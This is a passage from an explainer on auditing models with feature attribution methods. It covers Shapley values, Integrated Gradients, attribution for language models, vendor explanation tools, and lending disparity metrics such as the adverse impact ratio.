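The formula overestimates the chance of detection when the effect lies at the end of the range. If the score stayed flat for the first £4,000 and rose by 1 point over the last £1,000, each random raise would have a 0.2 chance of detecting the change, not 0.4, and the auditor would need 11 queries for a 90% chance of detecting it. If she instead spaced the raises evenly, at £1,667, £3,333 and £5,000, those three scores and the original would be certain to reveal any change of at least 1 point.

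Testing combinations of features takes far more queries. For ten features with the same ratios, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90%. If the effect appears only when all ten features are near the end of their ranges, the same reasoning gives about 22 million. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features unless the auditor knows more about the model. Direct queries therefore work well for a specific question about one or two features, but they can't replace a method for deciding which of many combinations to test.

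### Recourse and robustness

An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal needs recourse, a change she can make that would improve the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the features. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can make a change that improves the decision enough, the attribution points towards such a change. They call it robust if its attributions vary continuously with the features, so that very similar people get similar advice. They prove that for some continuous models no method can be both.

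The model *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows why. Suppose each person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Someone at *x* = −0.8 must move left, because moving right by 2 would raise the output by only 0.8. By symmetry, someone at *x* = 0.8 must move right. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. An attribution that points each person the right way must therefore be negative at −0.8 and positive at 0.8, so if it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between them. A zero attribution gives no direction, although everyone in that interval could raise the output by enough.

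SmoothGrad is continuous, and for this function it gives 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0. Fokkema and colleagues found similar failures of Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. One of their tests used a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, gradients and one version of LIME showed a way to increase the contrast. For another, every method gave a flat map, and changing the picture as the map indicated would have had no effect.

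Some models avoid this conflict. If the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays in the set, the arrow to the nearest approved input is both robust and recourse sensitive. The original lender's score, min(income, 50) − 2 × debt, meets this condition, and the arrow for the refused applicant leads to debts of 5. Neural networks will rarely have a convex set of approved inputs.

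Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict, and suggest giving people several options instead of a single direction. The applicant in the earlier example, who could qualify with either a higher income or lower debts, would then learn about both options. Their theorem concerns points where the right direction switches, whereas the theorem on complete and linear methods can apply to any applicant. Unlike that theorem, theirs does not depend on completeness, linearity or a baseline.

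### Shapley values for irrelevant features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) criticises exact Shapley values, so estimating them with more samples would not answer the objection. Its example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. In lending, such a tree could send an application for manual review if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three documents is missing. If a new customer submits all three, her application does not go to review.

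Her status as a new customer is irrelevant to this result, because nobody with complete documents goes to review. Formally, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here the only such set is the three documents. Yet if all 16 combinations of features are equally likely, customer status gets the largest Shapley value, +0.17, while each document gets −0.12.

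Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero score for at least one input. By the same measure, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 61.72% of the functions and had the highest score in 1.90%. Across the million or so pairs of function and input, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in about 10% of pairs and had the highest score in about 0.16%.

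One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Shapley values measure how the average output changes as features become known. Only new customers can go to review, so learning that someone is new doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. That effect is real, although customer status makes no difference once the documents are known to be complete. The model also uses customer status for other applicants, so the rule that unused features score zero does not apply. In addition, the count gives every possible function equal weight, so it is weak evidence of how often trained models behave this way.

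The reply justifies the calculation but not the usual reading of it. An applicant who sees customer status at the top of a chart will reasonably but wrongly conclude that it mattered to her result. Marques-Silva and Huang also considered whether the opposite signs could justify the ranking, and decided they could not, because customer status can neither guarantee the result nor change it.

The problem extends beyond yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs similar examples for models with numerical outputs, including models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes keeping Shapley's rule but changing the game, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes practical ways to compute such corrected scores. In one such game, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features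 in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Customer status then gets 0 and each document gets ⅓. This version matches what the applicant wants to know, but proving a guarantee requires reasoning about every possible input, which a black-box auditor can rarely do.

### Rankings when equally good models disagree

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under the Rashomon property, a ranking of correlated features cannot be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete all at once. The Rashomon property here means that equally good models can rank the same features in opposite orders, as happened with income and rent in the earlier retraining example. "Complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up to a total. A ranking that always puts income above rent or rent above income must either change after retraining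 or be wrong about one of the models. Leaving the two features tied avoids both problems but makes the ranking incomplete.

The paper's remedy, DASH, averages attributions over many models. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of models, and correlated features get equal credit, so DASH cannot rank them against each other. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features predict repayment. But an auditor examining a loan refusal needs to know about the specific model the lender used, which may rely on rent much more than the models do on average.

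## Attributions for language models

The earlier sections cover models that turn a fixed list of features into one number, such as a credit score. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the input. Each token it generates is therefore an output that becomes a feature in later steps, so the question "how much did this input contribute to the output?" can mean several things.

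### The attribution contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone settles five points, which together make up an "attribution contract":

- the score to explain, such as a token's probability
- what stays fixed
- which part of the output to explain
- the process by which the model generates text
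- which features can receive a share

Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the model writes "Le chien est noir." Three possible contracts are:

| Output explained | Features that can receive a share | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| "noir" | The prompt | "Le chien est" |
| "Le chien est noir" | The prompt | The generated text |

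Under the first contract, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. Under the second, most of it goes to "black". Holding "Le chien est" fixed means that the words stay in the model's input but the method does not vary them. The third contract explains the log-probability of the whole translation, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

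Here *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the translation.

Nguyen warns against reading an attribution made under the first contract as if it were made under the second. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a false claim, and a developer finds that most of the attribution for that claim falls on the summary's preceding words. The document may still have prompted the claim, since the preceding words received a share only because the first contract allows it. A developer who overlooks this may conclude that the document played no part.

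Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the short answers that OLMoE, an open model, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that carry no content. Holding the earlier output fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

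Attributions also depend on which score they explain. A model gives each candidate token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose "noir" and "blanc" are the only candidates and a prompt token raises both logits by 2. That token contributes +2 to the logit of "noir" but nothing to its probability, which depends on the difference between the two logits. In the same experiment, rankings based on the logit, the probability and the log-probability correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62.

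Correctness is a different target because the model does not compute a probability of being correct. Someone has to grade the answers, and the attribution then explains the grades. Suppose that deleting the full stop from the prompt makes the model omit the one in its translation. The exact text "Le chien est noir." becomes much less likely, so the prompt's full stop scores highly if that text is the target. It scores about zero if the target is a correct translation, because the translation is still correct without a full stop.

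The features can be tokens, sentences or whole retrieved documents. Single tokens can be hard to interpret. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Highlighting only "positive" seems to contradict the model's prediction, while highlighting the whole phrase explains it.

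### Gradients over token embeddings

Gradient methods need inputs that can change by small amounts. Tokens cannot, so these methods use each token's embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model first converts the token. They compute a score for each number in the embedding and combine these scores into one for the token. Integrated Gradients often uses an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. The points between that baseline and a real token's embedding do not correspond to actual tokens, so the method averages the model's behaviour over inputs that no text could produce.

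Completeness can also fail. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the model switches between these networks and its output jumps. Gradients don't capture these jumps, just as they don't in decision trees. With 50 steps, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output was 121% of that change. When Nguyen kept the choice of networks fixed along the path, the gap fell to 37%, and with 200 steps it was 17%.

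An auditor who checks only whether a set of attributions adds up would therefore reject one that was calculated honestly. The ranking still contained some information, since removing tokens in its order reduced the score faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested. But beating a random order is a low standard, and these results come mainly from one model and from answers of at most 16 tokens.

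### Deleting parts of the prompt

Perturbation methods carry over more directly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a common version, which replaces one prompt sentence at a time with end-of-text markers and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. If replacing a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, that sentence scores log 4, or about 1.4.

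The score depends on what the method puts in the sentence's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a substitute by averaging over every token that could stand in the same position, weighted by how likely the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt:

*A*ᵢ = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token *i* unknown) ]

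If the translation has a probability of 0.8 with "black" in the prompt and 0.02 on average over the alternatives, "black" scores log 40, or about 3.7. But if the prompt mentions elsewhere that the dog is black, the model will give "black" a high probability in that position, and the score will be close to zero.

Deleting one sentence at a time misses the effect of repeated content, just as occlusion missed the lender's deduction when either the postcode or the first name could trigger it. An auditor who suspects that several retrieved documents contain the same instruction, such as to recommend a certain product, should therefore remove all the copies together.

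In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects attributions. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the context in 20 reading-comprehension prompts, and counted only cases in which the model's output stayed the same. The attribution scores changed even in these cases. The rank correlation between the scores before and after the edits was 0.81 for deletion-based scores and 0.68 for attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token.

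Sengupta and colleagues propose a method that credits each part of the context only with information the other parts don't contain. They call it RISE, but it is unrelated to the random-mask method of the same name. Its rank correlation was only 0.31, which they defend as a deliberate shift of credit away from repeated text. But on their own measure of how badly duplicates distort the scores, where lower is better, it scored 0.50, against 0.29 for attention and 0.73 for deletion. In a second test, on 30 GPT-2 prompts, its results were identical to deletion's. Their proof implies that two exact copies of a decisive instruction would both score zero. The experiment is too small to show how often repetition distorts attributions, and the method does not solve the problem.

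One of their examples shows why the contract matters for deletion too. In a prompt with an instruction, three passages and a question, deletion gave the question 92% of the attribution, because almost any answer is unlikely without it. An auditor who wants to know which passage the answer came from should keep the question fixed and compare only the passages.

### Surrogate models for text-only access

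If an interface returns only text, an auditor cannot measure how much less likely the original answer becomes when the prompt is altered. The auditor can instead have the model answer each altered prompt and compare the new answer with the original. Nguyen treats this as a different contract, because it measures what the model would write instead. This may be closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it requires many answers, since most models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a claim appears in 60% of answers when the prompt includes a certain sentence and in 40% when it does not. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 100 answers to each version of the prompt. Testing 15 sentences one at a time would therefore take about 1,600 queries, including 100 for the original prompt.

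LIME can work this way, with the similarity between the old and new answers in place of the model's score. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, allowed it 1,000 queries per prompt. They propose training a surrogate once instead:

1. Collect prompts and the model's responses, which takes about 20,000 queries.
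2. Train a network to tell matching pairs of prompt and response from mismatched ones.
3. Train a second network to select the prompt sentences that best match a given response sentence, using the first network as the judge.

The second network then explains new responses without any further queries, so the total cost falls below LIME's after 20 prompts.

To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues had two open models write short biographies from lists of facts. For a chosen sentence of a biography, they generated new text from only the selected facts and from only the remaining facts. A separate model judged how well each new text supported the original sentence. The table gives the first result minus the second, so higher is better:

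| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking the same model which facts mattered | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The surrogate came close to LIME. Rezaee and colleagues report that it beat the models' own explanations, but it did so only for Llama. On a measure of similar wording, plain word matching scored about ten times as high as the surrogate for both models (0.240 and 0.247 against 0.023). The task, writing biographies from a list of facts, favours word matching, though a harder task might not. Rezaee and colleagues also trained a surrogate for GPT-4o-mini, a closed commercial model, but tested only whether the surrogate's choices agreed with those of other language models, which does not test faithfulness.

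The surrogate saves queries because it does not rerun the model on the case in dispute. For an auditor, this is also its main drawback, since the explanation is a guess based on the model's usual behaviour. If the model relied on something unusual in that case, the surrogate will miss it. The surrogate also becomes outdated when the provider changes the model.

### Chaining attributions through written reasoning

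Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a prompt states that Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and that each apple is worth £2. The model writes "Tom has 7 apples" and then "They are worth £14". The answer depends directly on the 7 and the £2, so a method that measures only direct influence may assign almost no attribution to the 3 and the 4.

Walker and Ewetz build a graph that also records how each generated sentence depends on earlier ones. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. The total influence of prompt sentence *p* on generated sentence *t* is then

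total(*t*, *p*) = *w*(*t*, *p*) + Σₛ *w*(*t*, *s*) × total(*s*, *p*)

where *w* is direct influence and *s* runs over the generated sentences before *t*. If the answer depends 80% on "Tom has 7 apples" and 20% on the price, and the 7 depends equally on the two quantities, the prompt sentences get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

They tested this on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five measures of direct influence. In all 80 deletion tests in the main comparison, removing sentences in the graph's order lowered the probability of the original output faster than removing them in order of direct influence. The average improvement was 16% on mathematics problems and 11% on two other tasks.

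A second test used mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It measured the fraction of relevant sentences whose attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The graph did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but its highest score was 0.635, so even in the best case more than a third of the relevant sentences fell outside that range.

Setting negative scores to zero hides instructions that the model overrode. If a prompt forbids legal advice and the model gives it anyway, the ban made that answer less likely, so the ban's direct score is negative and the graph shows no direct influence from it. The graph also covers only written steps, so it omits any consideration that affected the answer without appearing in the text.

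### Controlling how much text remains

Huang and Chan found a flaw in a common way of comparing these methods. The test treats each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping that word, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. If a method gives higher scores overall, the test keeps more words, so the method does better even if its ranking of the words is no better.

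On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, gradient methods kept about 20 words on average, while random scores kept 80. Because they kept more words, the random scores got higher sufficiency (0.132) than the gradient methods (0.086 to 0.089). Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random, with a sufficiency of 0.138 and 62 words kept.

Their solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words, π:

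(1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^α = π

Here *m* is the number of words and *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first keeps two words on average and the second keeps one, although they rank the words identically. With π set to one half, the second method's scores become about 0.65 and 0.35, and both methods keep two words on average.

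Huang and Chan repeated the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, using five datasets and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All eight attribution methods now beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models. On average comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. The methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. This result is discouraging for an auditor, who will usually read only the few highest-scoring words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the top words are in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task.

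The biography test has a similar weakness. Rezaee and colleagues kept the facts with scores above zero, so the methods could differ in how many facts they kept.

### Internal features and the GPT-2 experiment

Attribution methods can also score values inside the model. A single activation often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable idea, such as praise. Researchers call these entries features too, although they are not inputs to the language model. An attribution method can treat them as inputs to the later parts of the model.

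Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such attributions with the effects of direct intervention in GPT-2 Small. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then computed attributions for the probes. To measure real effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

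The table gives rank correlations between the attributions, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the effects of increasing each of 116 features:

| Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

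For the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, clearly more than they correlated with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not show that the SHAP values were miscalculated. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so the poor match with GPT-2 must have another cause. One likely reason is that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Another is that the SHAP values were averaged across sentences. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and the reference average. The 2,000 sentences and the reference set came from the same dataset, so these differences nearly cancel out when averaged, and the sign of the result depends largely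 on which sentences the researchers drew. The probe's weights do not have this problem, and they predicted the direction best.

Attributions for single sentences predicted direction better than the averages did, but still poorly. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, a feature that changed had a 79% chance of outranking one that did not. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the chance was 52%, hardly better than random. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly.

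The experiment covers one layer of GPT-2 Small, one autoencoder and one simple task. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 65 times as many. A single counterexample refutes the idea that agreement proves faithfulness, whatever the model's size. But the correlations may not hold in larger models, whose features and behaviour could be quite different. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so the developers of such models could repeat the test.

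### What an outsider can run on a closed model

The methods available to an outsider depend on what the model's interface returns:

| The interface returns | Methods an outsider can run |
|---|---|
| Text only | Deletion with new answers, text-only LIME, a trained surrogate |
| Probabilities of the tokens it writes | The same, plus deletion scored on the next token, such as "noir" |
| Probabilities of text the auditor supplies | Deletion, LIME and attribution graphs scored on the original answer |
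| Nothing, because the auditor has the weights | All of these, plus gradients, attention and internal features |

The second and third rows differ because changing the prompt usually changes the answer, and the probabilities of the new answer's tokens do not show how likely the old answer has become. Shilpika and colleagues say the probabilities their method needs are easy to get when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Providers can change what an interface returns, so an auditor should check the documentation at the time of the test and record the model version.

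For some questions, auditors may lose little by having access only to a model's text. In the biography test on Llama, LIME scored 0.149 with token probabilities and 0.131 without them. To test a specific suspicion, such as whether one retrieved document caused a claim, an auditor can remove the document and compare repeated answers using only the text. Auditors cannot examine internal features without the weights. They could study an open model's features instead, but the results would describe that model, not the closed one.

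## Vendor tools for explanation and bias detection

A lender can use existing software instead of programming attribution methods itself. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM have all offered tools that compute attributions or compare a model's results between groups of people, and smaller companies sell similar tools to banks and employers.

Such tool vendors have little stake in whether one customer's loan model looks fair. A system vendor, such as a company that sells credit-scoring software, explains its own product and usually also chooses the model, the attribution method and the baseline. Some companies do both kinds of work, so an auditor needs to ask whether an explanation covers the company's own product or a customer's model.

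### What the tools compute

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes attributions with the open-source SHAP library and calculates bias metrics with published formulas, according to the AWS notice *Clarify availability change*. Google's Vertex Explainable AI offers sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a library of metrics for measuring disparities and methods for reducing them. Its AI Explainability 360, from 2019, includes LIME and SHAP.

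| Tool | Attribution method | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | SHAP | Closed to new customers from 30 July 2026 |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, XRAI | Deprecated; shuts down on 16 March 2027 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI dashboard | SHAP on a substitute model, for tables of data | Microsoft still documented it in March 2026 |
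| IBM AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360 | Several, including LIME and SHAP | Open source |

With all of these tools, the customer supplies the data, decides which groups to compare, and sets the baseline or reference data where the method needs one. A report that a lender produces with Amazon's Clarify therefore depends on the lender's choices, and Amazon has not checked whether those choices suit an audit.

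For tabular data, Microsoft's method first trains a second model, a sum of decision trees, to imitate the customer's model. It then computes SHAP values for the imitation. This makes the calculation fast and lets it work on any model, but the attributions describe the imitation rather than the customer's model.

Suppose a lender's model deducts 10 points for certain postcodes, and the branch where people apply matches their postcode exactly. An imitation model that deducts 10 points by branch gives every real applicant the same score as the lender's model does. SHAP then correctly shows that the imitation uses the branch and ignores the postcode, which is the reverse of what the lender's model does. Comparing the two models' scores on real applicants would not reveal the mistake, but changing only the postcode and rerunning the lender's model would show that it uses the postcode.

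The imitation can also miss rare rules. The dashboard displays at most 5,000 data points, and Microsoft tells customers with more data to reduce it to that number first. A penalty that affects one applicant in 1,000 would then appear in about five rows, too few for the imitation to learn reliably.

For images, Microsoft also offers guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Microsoft credits SHAP with "consistency, accuracy, and fairness". In Shapley's theory, fairness concerns how the method divides credit among features, so SHAP can be fair in this sense even when the model it explains is discriminatory.

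### Disparity metrics

Disparity metrics do not require an attribution. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B:

difference in approval rates = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18

ratio of approval rates = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Researchers call the difference the statistical or demographic parity difference, and the ratio the disparate impact or adverse impact ratio. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study of explanation tools in American consumer lending, reports that lenders often aim for a ratio of at least 0.8 and that some use 0.9 internally.

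With only 100 people in each group, both numbers are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.53 to 0.93, so the lender's long-run ratio could be above 0.8. The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from approvals or refusals. If the lender approved 98 of 100 people in group A and 96 of 100 in group B, the approval ratio would be 0.98, well above 0.8, even though group B would be refused twice as often.

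Other metrics take into account who would have repaid. Suppose the two groups in the original example break down like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 56 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Would default | 30 | 50 |
| Would default, and approved | 4 (13%) | 2 (4%) |
| All approved | 60 | 42 |

People who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, so the difference in true positive rates, often called the equal opportunity difference, is zero, but the ratio of approval rates is still 0.70. A vendor could truthfully report either number. The metrics' names can also mislead, because Blattner and colleagues treat default as the "positive" outcome, while this calculation uses repayment.

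A lender can rarely fill in such a table for applicants it rejected. The data that Blattner and colleagues used for testing lacked outcomes for 108,015 of 337,737 applicants, mainly because of rejections.

The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. If the average predicted risk of default is 20% in one group and 14% in the other, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the result is 0.6. Because it compares scores instead of decisions, moving the approval threshold does not change it, but does change the approval ratio. Most of the models in the lending study had a ratio of around 0.7 when the researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of approved applicants were predicted to default. The ratio reached 0.8 when the models approved anyone with a predicted risk below roughly 30% to 40%. Attributions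 for the predicted risk would have been the same at every threshold.

Conditional metrics compare only people who are alike in certain respects, and someone has to choose those respects. Blattner and colleagues used SHAP to find each model's five most important features, then compared the groups' average scores among applicants in the same half of the range on all five. Matching people on the features a model relies on most can remove the disparity an auditor is looking for. If a lender's scores depended only on postcode, comparing people within each postcode would show no difference between ethnic groups, however unequal the overall results were.

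### Disparities without an attribution

A disparity can arise even when the protected attribute is not an input. Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least five years of credit history and uses no other information. Sixty people in group A and 42 in group B meet this condition, which gives the ratio of 0.70. An attribution for any refused applicant correctly assigns the whole decision to credit history. Group membership has no score because the model never receives it.

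Blattner and colleagues found much the same pattern in models trained on real data. The four models they built did not use race, location or income estimates. For testing, the researchers inferred each applicant's race or ethnicity from surname and address. Black and Hispanic applicants together were approved at about 70% of the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. The researchers expect disparities to be smaller in lenders' finished models, because lenders revise their models to reduce such disparities.

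Sex can also have a large attribution when men and women have equal approval rates. This may happen if a lender adds points for women that exactly offset their lower average incomes. The attribution shows whether the model uses sex, while the disparity metric measures how results differ between men and women.

Google Cloud tells customers that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair or unbiased, and advises them to examine the training data and evaluation metrics as well. On the same page, Google says that an attribution shows whether the model is using a feature. This is too strong, because a feature that the model uses can still score zero, as earlier examples showed. Microsoft recommends its explanations for finding out whether a model relies on sensitive features or on features closely correlated with them. That is a reasonable way to look for the cause of a disparity,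 but someone has to measure the disparity separately.

In November 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. Gender was not an explicit input, so a feature attribution would not have listed it. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's records and the underwriting data of nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. It noted that some customers had expected spouses with shared finances to get the same terms, whereas the bank assessed each person's own credit record. The department also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Better explanations might have settled some individual complaints sooner, but finding out whether women were treated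 worse required a comparison across applicants.

### Influence through other features

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, tried to measure how much a model depends on information about an attribute, including information from proxies. They alter the other features until those features no longer predict the attribute, rerun the same model, and record how much its accuracy falls or how many of its predictions change.

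For a numerical feature and two groups, the method pairs people who have the same rank within their groups and gives both the midpoint of their values. If the median credit history is eight years in group A and four in group B, the median person in each group gets six. Doing this at every rank gives the groups identical distributions of credit history. The lender that requires five years would then approve the same share of both groups, somewhere between 42% and 60%. The adjustment would change 18 of the lender's 200 decisions, whereas changing only a recorded group label would change none.

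Adler and colleagues compared their method with a direct audit, which disturbs a feature and leaves its proxies alone. On census data, with a decision tree that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the share of predictions that stayed the same was:

| Attribute removed | Direct audit | Indirect audit |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100% | 92% |
| Sex | 100% | 87% |

The tree made almost no direct use of either attribute, but some of its predictions depended on features that carried information about them.

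Small effects need caution because the method can report them for features the model does not use. In a test on artificial data, removing an unused random feature still changed 4% of the tree's predictions. That feature had a unique value for each row, so removing information about it disturbed the features the tree did use. The method also handles the other features one at a time, so it can miss a proxy made up of several features together. An auditor needs the protected attribute, or an estimate of it, for every person in the data. A large indirect effect does not show that the lender did anything wrong, because length of credit history may also be a useful predictor of repayment.

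### Attribution size and changed decisions

An auditor with a limited budget may want to use attributions to choose which decisions to review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on a model he trained on census data to stand in for a hiring system. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. For each person, he set these three inputs to the values of the group he treated as privileged, kept the others fixed, and reran the model. The decision changed for 8% of people, and 0.9% of people had been rejected but would have advanced with the privileged group's values.

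He then tested how well several signals picked out the changed decisions, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a changed decision ranks above an unchanged one. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Signal | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score when the protected inputs change | 0.963 |
| Closeness of the score to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
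| Protected inputs' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

Barach concludes that raw attribution size cannot identify these decisions. His experiment tested the protected inputs' share of the total attribution, though, and did not test their raw size on its own. A simple example shows why both can fail. Suppose scores start at 20, people advance with 50, and the protected inputs subtract 6 points from each of two candidates:

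| | Other inputs | Score | Score without the deduction | Protected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | +4 | 18 | 24 | 60% |
| Candidate 2 | +34 | 48 | 54 | 15% |

Only candidate 2 would have advanced without the deduction. The raw size is 6 for both candidates, so it can't distinguish them, and the share ranks them in the wrong order.

The winning signal's success is less impressive than it looks, because the signal comes from the same rerun, with the protected inputs altered, that Barach used to define a changed decision. Comparing the two runs already shows exactly which decisions changed, so an auditor who can run both doesn't need a signal to predict them. The signal, which is the size of the change in score, also ignores the threshold. In the example, it is 6 points for both candidates. It probably did well because the model was a logistic regression, whose predicted probabilities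 move fastest around 50%, so large changes tended to occur near the threshold.

His worked example also shows a gap between the explanation and the decision. One rejected candidate's score rose by about 38 points when the protected inputs changed, but the explanation attributed only 21.5 points to those inputs (9.83 to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race). It left more than 16 points unexplained because it came from a linear approximation of the model.

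Reversing every changed decision raised the ratio of women's to men's success rates from 0.078 to 0.449, but did not make the rates equal. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and working hours that differ between the groups. The study supports using direct reruns rather than attribution shares to find changed decisions. Because Barach chose the model and data himself and did not test a commercial hiring system, the study cannot show how often real hiring systems make such decisions.

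### Seven companies' tools on the same credit models

The lending study by Blattner and colleagues is the most detailed test of commercial tools discussed here. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, carried it out with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. They published results in 2022 and an updated report in 2023. The seven participating companies were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI.

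The researchers used credit bureau records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 features, and a larger neural network and a sum of decision trees on 652. The companies received the same four models. For each of 3,000 rejected applicants, they had to name the four features that contributed most to the rejection, since American lenders usually give up to four reasons. Five companies did this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

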